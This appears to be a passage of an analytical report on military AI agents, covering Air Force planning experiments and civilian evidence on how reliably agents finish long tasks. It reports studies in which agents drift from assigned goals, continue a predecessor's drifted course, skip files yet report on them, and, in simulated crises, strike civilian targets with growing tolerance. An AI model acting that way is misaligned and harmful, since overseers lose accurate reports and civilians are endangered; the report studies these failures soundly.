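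Checking the tools' output could take a long time. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute per solution, an officer would need five hours to check the options for a single problem, and if 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be faulty. The tools also ranked their solutions, so an officer could check only the top few. A tool's value would then depend mostly on whether those few are sound, which a percentage averaged over all its solutions doesn't measure.

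In the third experiment, American, Canadian and British personnel worked on harder problems. They had to plan airstrikes, find new bases for aircraft whose own base was damaged, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled Navy ship that was drifting. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people. Seven teams took part, and Ohlund gave the figure only for the best of their tools. One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions". She seems to have meant that these plans were good enough to build on, rather than that 80% of plans were valid.

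People who quote the 97% next to the general's warning are therefore comparing experiments with different tasks. The 97% is also less impressive than it looks, and Ohlund gave many of the reasons himself in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The Air Force deliberately gave the participants problems outside their normal training, about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents and one hour to find solutions, and put them under pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The 48% describes people in those conditions, and an experienced planning staff with its usual data would probably do better.

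The winning tool's developers, by contrast, had gone through the briefing package beforehand, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could process. The time of under a minute presumably excludes this work. In a real operation, somebody would have to repeat it whenever the guidance changed, or the tool would have to run without it, and the experiment didn't show how well the tool would perform then.

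The test was also easier in one respect that matters when comparing it with DASH 2. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so the organisers announced weather effects by hand, such as the closure of an airfield. The general's example of a subtle error involved weather. The tools may have improved between the two experiments, but some of the 97% could be due to the absence of problems that had led to errors before.

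Ohlund said that his team observed no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, in the third experiment. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* used that word in its headline for the failures in the second. But a plan with the wrong sensor contains an omission rather than invented output, so a tool can be free of hallucinations and still write plans that fail. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense explains who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine.

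The experiment is good evidence that software working from carefully prepared data can plan better than people who are rushed and outside their specialty. This is useful to know because people in a war are often both. It is weak evidence about how the software would compare with a trained staff. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can execute.

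The 2025 results are even weaker as evidence about agents. In Warrior Maven's *air force ai shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds*, Ohlund credits them to "artificial intelligence or agentic workflows, large language models, et cetera", and a colleague adds that a lot of it was solid coding. Conventional software that searches through combinations of aircraft and weapons could also produce hundreds of options in seconds. Without separate results for each tool, outsiders cannot tell whether the best tool was an agent.

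### From single tools to a chain

In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools in a two-week experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, a second ranked the weapons or other capabilities for doing it, and a third added the supporting forces and wrote the courses of action. Different companies built the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. The setup looks more like a workflow than an agent because the three steps came in a set order, but it is closer to real staff work than the earlier experiments were.

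The main result so far is an estimate by Capt. Adam Sochia, who said his team could do five or six taskings with the tool in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. Some of the gain may come from practice, since he was comparing the same team a week apart. The developers also sat directly behind the crews and changed the software as they went. Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the laboratory, said that the volume and quality of the submitted plans rose remarkably in the second week (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*).

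In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that the data was still being analysed and that early trends showed faster decisions. Neither account gives the share of plans that were usable, which matters more here than in a test of a single tool because each tool can add errors. If each of three tools were right 97% of the time and their errors were unrelated, about 91% of the finished plans would be free of error.

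The Air Force ran another DASH in July. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes it as a challenge to build tools that recommend actions against targets and rapidly generate courses of action. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports on the workload of the crew, which a Space Force officer led, and on how smoothly the companies' tools connected, but again gives no figure for usable plans. An official said the Air Force designed the arrangement so that tools that pass can move to classified networks for operational use. It would be better if the Air Force published a figure comparable with the 97% before moving them.

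### Simulated opponents and simulated wars

A staff can also test a plan by playing it against an opponent in a wargame, and the Air Force wants agents on both sides. In November 2025 it asked companies for systems in which agents represent "every entity" in a wargame, react to events on their own, and play against each other or alongside people. A year later Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said the tools that explore the American side's courses of action would explore the enemy's equally well. His remarks, reported in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026), describe intentions and give no results.

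If the same model writes the plan and plays the enemy, it may overlook the same move in both roles, which would make the plan look safer than it is. Niewood said that adversaries may think differently and may put different guardrails on their technology. The Air Force is working with intelligence agencies to understand how adversaries would use AI. China is the hardest case because it hasn't recently fought a major regional war that planners could compare with a simulated one.

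Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which language models played a side, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, each acting as an agent over many turns. All three chose some civilian targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models' average score for tolerance of civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

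These models are now old, and Drinkall doesn't claim that the results predict how a system adapted for military use would behave. The finding that models differ is probably more durable. A headquarters that replaces the model in its planning software, perhaps for contractual reasons, may also change the software's tolerance for civilian harm. And if that tolerance rises over a long crisis, a short trial will understate it for any of these models.

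### Counter-drone purchases after Falcon Peak

The clearest case of agents doing analysis for a real decision is in procurement. In September 2026 companies demonstrated counter-drone equipment at Falcon Peak, a month-long military exercise near the southern US border. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Army-led group that coordinates defences against drones, put the test data into a repository it calls a "tech arsenal" and is using agents to sort through the data. Vincent (2026), in *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak*, reports that the task force expected to choose what to buy within days.

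Its director, Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, gave the example of asking in plain English for active radars that detect small drones between one and four kilometres away and cost no more than $15,000. He can ask for every one the military has tested in the last 10 years, in a table ranked by performance. This is a sensible job for an agent because it only involves reading data, and staff can look up the test behind any entry in the table.

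Results from across the 10 years may not be comparable, though. Ross also said that the department published common test standards only earlier in 2026, and that everything tested since then has been measured the same way. A radar tested in 2018 may have faced different drones at different distances from one tested at Falcon Peak. An agent can put both results in the same table, and the table will look the same whether or not they are comparable. Ross cautioned that the output is only as good as the data and that there is still work to do. He gave no figure for how often the rankings are right.

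### The classification pilot

On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot program that will use AI to help decide the classification level of information. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, a limited version has to be running within 180 days, by early April 2027. The program will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), which the Air Force developed. In his memo, Feinberg calls ACME a suite of "artificial intelligence-aided tools". ACME may include agents, but there is not yet good reason to count it as one.

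The department has a strong case for changing how it handles classified information. Hundreds of officials can make the initial decision to classify information. They often use outdated software and make many errors, and there is a backlog of roughly 140 million pages on paper. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, who thinks automation could reduce both overclassification, which keeps information from allies who need it, and underclassification, which can expose a plan.

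Classifying a document too low is harder to repair than classifying it too high, because an official can lower a classification later but nobody can take back a document that an adversary has already read. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will also become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, the first rulings on whether information needs protection. Other staff follow those rulings when they mark their own documents, so one wrong entry could spread to thousands of files. Wallin, like Lee of Broadcom, also worries about harmless records that become sensitive in combination. A system that checks documents one at a time would be likely to miss them.

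The Pentagon did not immediately tell reporters which models the pilot will use. ACME's accuracy should be easier to measure than the quality of a battle plan, because experienced officials could classify a sample of documents without seeing ACME's answers.

### Outside the United States

As Drinkall notes, the United States offers the most public evidence. Accounts of other countries are much thinner. The United Kingdom has tried out training simulations that use language models, from the company Hadean, and a tool from Adarga that combines intelligence from many sources. Drinkall reports no results from either trial. British personnel also took part in DASH 3, so some have used American planning tools in tests.

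The best-documented system for NATO is Sky Blue, a shared data environment described in Stanley's testimony. CDAO built it with European Command, and the United States, NATO and the European Union use it to coordinate military aid and training for Ukraine. Sky Blue hosts the War Data Platform. An agent could use such a system, but Stanley didn't say that one does.

Drinkall, citing a 2019 work, reports that China has made the use of AI in military planning a national priority. That priority predates the language models on which current agents depend, and it is a poor guide to what Chinese staffs use today.

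## How reliably do agents finish long tasks?

Officials describing military agents have given almost no figures on how often the agents finish a long task correctly. Civilian researchers have measured this many times, mostly on programming and office work. Some arithmetic helps in interpreting their results and in understanding why an agent that seldom makes a mistake can still fail often.

### Errors over many steps

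If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, it completes all n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. The invented truck-parts task had 40 steps, so an agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete the whole task correctly in 67% of runs (0.99⁴⁰). At 99.9% per step it would succeed in 96% of runs, and at 95% in only 13%. To give the supply officer a fully correct result in 99% of runs, the agent could make only about one error per 4,000 steps.

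Self-correction can raise these figures a lot. If the agent that is right 99% of the time repairs half of its errors, it succeeds in 82% of runs instead of 67%. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it succeeds in 96%. But an agent that rechecks its work may also introduce errors into correct steps. If it repairs half of its errors but spoils one correct step in 200, its success rate falls back to 67%.

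What the agent checks its work against also matters. Step 38 of the truck task compares the draft orders with the stock figures, which would catch an order for more parts than a depot holds. It wouldn't reveal that the agent had already left the sixth part off its list.

The assumption that errors are independent is the least realistic one, because errors often share a cause. If an agent misreads the date format in one run out of 100, gets all 40 steps of that run wrong, and makes no errors in the other 99, it is right on 99% of steps and 99% of its runs succeed. With independent errors, the same accuracy per step would mean that only about 67% of runs succeed.

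The formula can also be too optimistic. The agent rereads a longer text in every round, and if it makes more mistakes as the text grows, its success rate on short tasks will overstate its success rate on long ones. Richard and colleagues point out that even if testers have measured how much a single output varies, this variation behaves differently over a chain of steps. Testers therefore can't safely calculate the reliability of a 40-step task by testing one step and multiplying.

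### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A language-model agent can produce different results from the same starting point, so researchers run it several times on each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which used ten runs on each of 500 tasks, describes the usual measures. Average success is the share of all runs that succeed, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed.

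The last two can differ greatly for the same agent. The table assumes that runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. The final column covers a report that an office produces every working day for a month.

| Success in one run | At least one of 5 runs succeeds | All 5 succeed | All 22 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% | Almost never |
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% | 0.7% |
| 90% | Over 99.99% | 59% | 10% |
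| 99% | Over 99.99% | 95% | 80% |
| 99.9% | Over 99.99% | 99.5% | 98% |

Pass@k is a fair measure when somebody can easily recognise a good result. A programmer with automatic tests can let an agent write the same function five times and keep a version that passes. A supply officer who receives five different lists of missing parts has no such test, and would have to redo much of the work to find out which list is right. In routine work, people use the result of every run, so pass^k is the better measure.

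Researchers often have more runs than they need for a given k, and they can use all of them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimate. If C of N runs succeeded, then

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k runs from the N − C failures) / (ways to choose k runs from all N).

For example, suppose three of ten runs succeeded and k is 2. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 21 contain two failures and the other 24 contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%. Only three pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%.

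According to the same paper, pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current model, and neither predicts nor limits how well the model will do after more training. A high pass@k therefore shows that the agent can do the task, but not that it will become reliable.

Average success over many tasks also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. One agent might always succeed on four tasks in five and never on the fifth, while another has an 80% chance on every task. Both average 80%, but the first would succeed five times in a row on 80% of tasks and the second on about 33%. The first agent is much easier to use, because a unit can learn during a trial period which tasks not to give it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* criticizes many papers for reporting only average success, too often from a single run per task. One run per task can't distinguish between these two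 agents.

### How much recent agents vary

Real agents are somewhere between these two extremes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran 87 tasks five times each with a Sonnet model from Anthropic. The model's average success rate was 19.3%. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 all five times, for a pass^5 of 13.8%. If it had had the same 19.3% chance on every task, it would have passed all five runs on about one task in 3,700, so it was far more consistent than chance would predict. Still, it passed the other 12 tasks only some of the time, and a single run could have recorded any of them as a success.

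The paper also compared several models on the same 50 tasks. Results changed between runs on 18% of tasks for a GPT model called Sol and on 46% for Sonnet, so buyers can consider consistency when choosing a model. Repeat runs tended to do worse on tasks where the original benchmark had recorded a success, and better where it had recorded a failure. An agent chosen because of one impressive demonstration will probably do worse in later use for the same reason.

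An agent's average score can stay steady even when its results on individual tests change from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one model, GLM-5.1, five times on 32 test points. The model's overall quality score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of less than one point. Yet 16 of the 32 points passed in some runs and failed in others, 15 passed every time, and one always failed. The gains and losses cancelled out in the average, so a steady average does not show that an agent will complete a particular task reliably.

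The researchers picked a mid-range model so that the variation would show. Newer models have overtaken it, but their results still vary. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes ShellBench, a benchmark of personal tasks that involve email, calendars, spreadsheets, receipts and out-of-date information. The organisers ran each task three times under identical conditions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

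ShellBench is closer to staff work than coding tests are, because the agent has to work through messy records that disagree. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases, an error that supply staff would recognise. About 10% of the attempts that generally produced the right result broke at least one safety requirement, so counting only correct answers would overstate how well the agents did.

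The software around the model also changed the scores. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in an environment called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. A score therefore measures a model together with its tools and control loop. When the Pentagon puts a commercial model on GenAI.mil and staff connect it to their own files, the resulting system differs from the one the benchmark's organisers tested.

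Other recent tests show similar average success rates. *WildClawBench* has 60 tasks for a personal assistant, such as settling a meeting time over several rounds of email and finding contradictions in search results. Its best score was 62.2% at first and later 67.2%. On Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, where agents work by typing commands into a computer, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads with 67.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 64.1%. Leading models therefore still fail about one in three of these tasks, which were chosen for their difficulty. Because benchmark designers replace tasks when models catch up, the scores don't mean that agents have stalled at two-thirds.

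Averages reveal little about which tasks agents finish reliably. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), named after an industrial quality-control method (define, measure, analyse, improve, control), tests analysis that takes several stages. Its tasks are labelled "go", "divert" or "stop", which seem to describe whether the agent should carry on, take another route or refuse to continue. To pass a task, an agent had to make every decision correctly in all three attempts. Of the 13 agents, 11 passed none of the "divert" tasks, and the best agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed about one in nine. Whenever GPT-6 Astra succeeded at a "stop" task once, it succeeded in all three attempts.

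The "divert" result is a bad sign for logistics, where much of the skill is in noticing that the normal route won't work. In the case of the truck part on order since 2017, an agent that carries on will count on a delivery that isn't coming, and one that stops will leave the sergeant without an answer. The "divert" failures also recurred across attempts, so running the agent three times and taking the majority answer wouldn't have helped.

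Staff documents are also difficult because people amend the same plan or standing order many times. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* measures something comparable in software. It has 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints, and tracks how code deteriorates as agents keep working on it. GPT-6 Astra solved 69.39% of checkpoints by the benchmark's "core" measure but only 16.33% by its "strict" one. Much of the agent's code apparently does its main job but fails in some respects. An operation order with one bad line still reads perfectly well, so the error may be harder to notice than one that stops a program from running.

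Some variation between runs has causes outside the agent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which studies agents that operate ordinary software, separates three possible sources: randomness in the model and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the plan the agent adopts. A supply officer can reduce the ambiguity in instructions. For example, "Which trucks will lack a part within 30 days?" doesn't specify whether a part due on day 29 counts as missing, so two runs could give different but defensible answers.

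Two runs can also reach the same answer through different steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures consistency of outcome, trajectory and cost separately, and notes that varying sequences of actions make it harder to audit compliance. Such variation can make it harder for a headquarters to explain later why it moved fuel from one unit to another, even when the agent's answer was right.

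### Time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, produces the best-known measure of how long a task agents can finish, called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, most of which involve software, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

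A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of finishing a particular 16-hour task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

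METR also counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it up. It treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, checking 10,000 stock records is a short task, even if it would take a clerk weeks, and pass^k describes it better than a time horizon does. Finding out why a convoy plan keeps failing, when each fix brings up a new problem, is much more like METR's long tasks.

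The 50% horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, was 12 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

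METR published the newest results on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months. It doesn't give a success rate for the week-long tasks, though METR's headline figures are normally for 50%. If the report is right, horizons measured before autumn 2026 no longer describe the best models.

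The exact values are much less certain than the trend. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few tasks to show where its limit was. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. On its website, METR describes any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with the task set it was using at the time, so the figure for Mythos Preview is best read as a lower bound.

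For staff work, the 80% horizons are more useful than the 50% horizons, and they are much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a then-record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model in late 2025, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. A unit that had switched to the new model for half-hour jobs might have noticed no improvement. In May 2026, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

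In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address reliable performance at all. That overstates the problem a little, since the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends and METR expects the same at higher levels. But he is right that there are no data at 95% or 99%, the levels at which an office might stop checking every result.

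### An estimate for 99%

METR's curve can give a rough idea of what the data might show. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the time a person needs. In a simple form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Mythos Preview, h is 16 hours. The curve passes through 80% at 3 hours 6 minutes if b is about 0.84.

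| Success rate | Length of task on this curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | About 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 95% | About 30 minutes |
| 99% | About 4 minutes |

The bottom three rows are extrapolated from two points, and the 4-minute figure could easily be wrong by a large factor. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours, which would more than double the 99% horizon, to nearly 10 minutes. The 50% horizon is also only a lower bound. If its true value were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed at 3 hours 6 minutes, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon would fall to under a minute. An agent that is better at very long tasks would then look worse at very short ones, which is an artefact of forcing one smooth curve through both points.

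METR gives good reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which reliable human times are hard to get. Broken tasks would also matter much more, because if the automatic scoring is faulty on one task in a hundred, a perfect agent will score 99%.

If a competent newcomer would need two hours for the truck-parts task, and if supply work were as easy for the agent as METR's software tasks, the curve gives a success rate of about 85%. That is equivalent to a 99.6% chance of getting each of the 40 steps right. Even at that rate, a supply officer who used the agent every working day would get a wrong answer about once a week.

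### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified. Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that agents do much worse on ordinary work than on tasks like these, even when the work is mostly computing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

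These gains are rapid, and the October figures exceed anything measured in the spring, but they are still far short of a 50% success rate on tasks that take a working week. A curve of METR's type, drawn through the middle of the two October ranges, gives a 50% success rate for tasks of a little over two hours and 80% for tasks of about 16 minutes.

Naam, a technology writer, did a more careful calculation that adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests, and also got 16 minutes for OpenAI. His estimate for Google was around nine minutes. Horizons predicted from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's.

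Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled professionals who are new to the project, while the companies' tasks belong to researchers who know their own systems. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. If the expert were ten times faster, a gap of three or four times would remain. A supply office would need the same adjustment, since a sergeant with eight years in the job will do in 20 minutes what takes a new arrival all morning.

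The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those for launching it, and 25% of those for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Agents in general may find it easier to watch a process and report on it than to start or build something. If so, an agent that monitors unit readiness would be more dependable than one that drafts a sustainment plan, but no public military data confirm this.

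The figures are OpenAI's own estimates. High figures help the company sell agents, but it also wants regulators to believe that people still control its research, and figures that are too high would make that harder.

### Military records and civilian scores

METR's tasks leave out several features of military work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. Software can score every task, none involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. Wartime logistics consists largely of dividing limited resources among units that all want them, and a wrong shipment can take weeks to correct. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it.

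METR's November update partly filled this gap by adding tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither task closely resembles writing a course of action, but both lack an answer key, as that work does. The same models that finish a week of programming may therefore be poor at judging whether a plan is any good, which is the part of planning that matters most to a commander.

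The difference may come from how easily the work can be checked. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify an answer and developers can use that check in training. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to verify. Some staff work is easy to verify, such as whether five transfer orders match the depots' stock, but a forecast of which parts will run short in 18 months cannot be checked until then.

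The growth trend in time horizons probably carries over to other fields better than the scores do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR reports similar exponential growth outside software but different absolute values, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A logistics agent in 2027 will very likely be better than one in 2026, but no civilian benchmark can establish how well either works with the Defense Logistics Agency's records.

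An agent's success rate should be compared with that of the people who do the work now. METR's human completion times come only from successful attempts, so they don't show how often skilled people fail. In the third DASH experiment, hurried officers working outside their specialty produced usable plans 48% of the time. A staff that has never counted its own errors can't tell whether an agent with an 80% success rate would be less reliable than its own people.

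## What goes wrong during a task, and how can an adversary cause it?

In the invented truck-parts task, the supply officer approved five correct orders but still lost a truck three weeks later because the agent had wrongly counted a sixth part as on its way. A 40-step task can go wrong in several other ways. Most can happen without an enemy, but an enemy who controls some of the text an agent reads can deliberately cause a few. Armed forces have published very little about how their agents fail, so the evidence here comes from civilian experiments and incidents at AI companies. Richard and colleagues describe hypothetical military versions of many of these failures.

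### Out-of-date records

In step 9, the agent read the database correctly, but the order it found dated from 2017 and nobody had cleared it. *MoM* (2026), a proposal for agent memory, argues that agents need the source and status of each fact, as well as its content, to determine what is currently true.

The agent could still have caught the mistake, since a part ordered nine years ago is unlikely to arrive next week. But agents often miss such clues. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions, and traced each failure to the earliest error that led to it. The median error came 18% of the way through the run, which would be around step 7 of 40. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool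 flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but no response removed the wrong information.

The study covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents notice a clue and recover. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95. Still, the pattern matches an earlier experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business, a much smaller supply problem than a battalion's. Every model had some runs that went off course because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops.

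### Sources the agent never opens

In steps 14 to 28 the agent queries three depots. Suppose a fourth depot, listed in a separate file, has the part and is only an hour away. If the agent never opens that file, its recommendation will be poor even if every figure in its comparison of depots is correct.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how often agents skip material. It gave 12 models five review tasks, such as auditing the code of a billing service or turning a software team's backlog into a plan. The files for each task were short enough for every model to read all of them at once. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. By this generous standard, agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

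The files also contained planted defects. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Skill at analysis therefore made little difference when an agent had not read all the evidence.

These rates are probably higher than an office would see on simple jobs, because the researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading and found that simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying the rates to all agent work. A supply agent that queries a database may also have fewer places to look. But the test agents skipped files they were asked to review, so an agent may not open every source named in a request.

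In one of Richard and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the sea around a group of ships and chooses which radars and other sensors to query based on where it judges the picture to have gaps. If it wrongly judges an area to be covered, it has no reason to query the sensor that would correct the error.

### Inferences that turn into observations

In step 13, the agent saves a list of the parts that will run short. Suppose it has also read a mechanic's note that the unit plans to reorder a filter, and it saves "filter reordered". The trajectory still contains the original note, so anyone who checked it could find the mistake. But a month later, the agent in another session may read only the saved list and assume the filter has been reordered.

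Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 notes that language models had written to memory from long conversations. They checked each note against its citations, then searched more of the earlier conversation for support. After the wider search, 17% to 21% of the notes were still unsupported. In one case, a woman hoped to start a sports academy, but the note recorded that she was actively building it.

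Repeated rewriting seemed to make this worse. As models consolidated their notes, the share of notes that had changed an event's status (planned, uncertain or complete) rose from 15.8% to 78.1% by the fourth round with the Gemma model, and from 12% to 92.6% with Qwen. Liu and Zhao call these trends descriptive because other things also changed between rounds. In a better-controlled test of the consequences, they used questions that depended on a note. A distorted note raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points compared with a correct one. Removing a correct note did at least as much damage, so simply deleting notes is not a solution.

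The conversations were about everyday life, and models supplied most of the labels, although people who reviewed a sample agreed with 96% of it. Supply records have more fixed fields than conversations, which should help, but the differences between "planned", "ordered" and "shipped" are the kind of distinction that the models lost.

A hypothetical naval example from Richard and colleagues shows why this is difficult to notice. An officer coming on watch inherits a picture that mixes sensor detections with the agent's inferences, and the screen doesn't show which is which. The software version hasn't changed since the last test, so nothing prompts a retest.

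### Goals that change on the way

The supply officer wants to know which trucks will lack a part and what to do about it. An agent might gradually treat this as an instruction to eliminate every shortage. By step 33 it could be drafting transfers that fill the battalion's shelves by emptying a depot that another unit depends on. Each order would match the stock figures, so it would pass the check in step 38.

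*Technical Report* (2025), an experiment on goal drift, found that every agent it evaluated drifted to some degree from its assigned goal over long runs with competing objectives. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Each agent ran an imaginary investment fund with orders to maximise profit, but received messages urging it to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, all the newer models kept to the goal almost perfectly, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

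The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading experiments. In a version where the goal changed partway, many models put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones GPT-4o-mini had bought.

A headquarters that replaces one company's model with another's, as the Pentagon ordered in the dispute with Anthropic, could have the same problem. The new agent might place sensible orders but leave its predecessor's bad ones open. The experiment used only ten runs per setting and models from 2025, and a second environment, an emergency room, gave quite different results. It is reasonable evidence that old trajectories can mislead a new model, but too limited to show how often this would happen in an office.

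People may also find it hard to recognise drift from the outside. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that reorders priorities across several levels of command. It might do this in response to new intelligence, as it should, or because it misread the commander's intent. The commander would see the same new list of priorities in both cases.

### Mistakes passed between agents

The truck agent could assign each depot to a separate subagent. One of them might report that "twelve filters are available at the northern depot" when the depot has reserved all twelve for someone else. The main agent receives only that sentence, not the database row with its reservation code, so it has no sign of the error.

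Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted single false claims in groups of cooperating agents and tracked how many agents came to rely on them. They tested six common frameworks and fitted a model borrowed from the study of contagion. In its simplest form, a false claim spreads at first if

β × ρ > δ.

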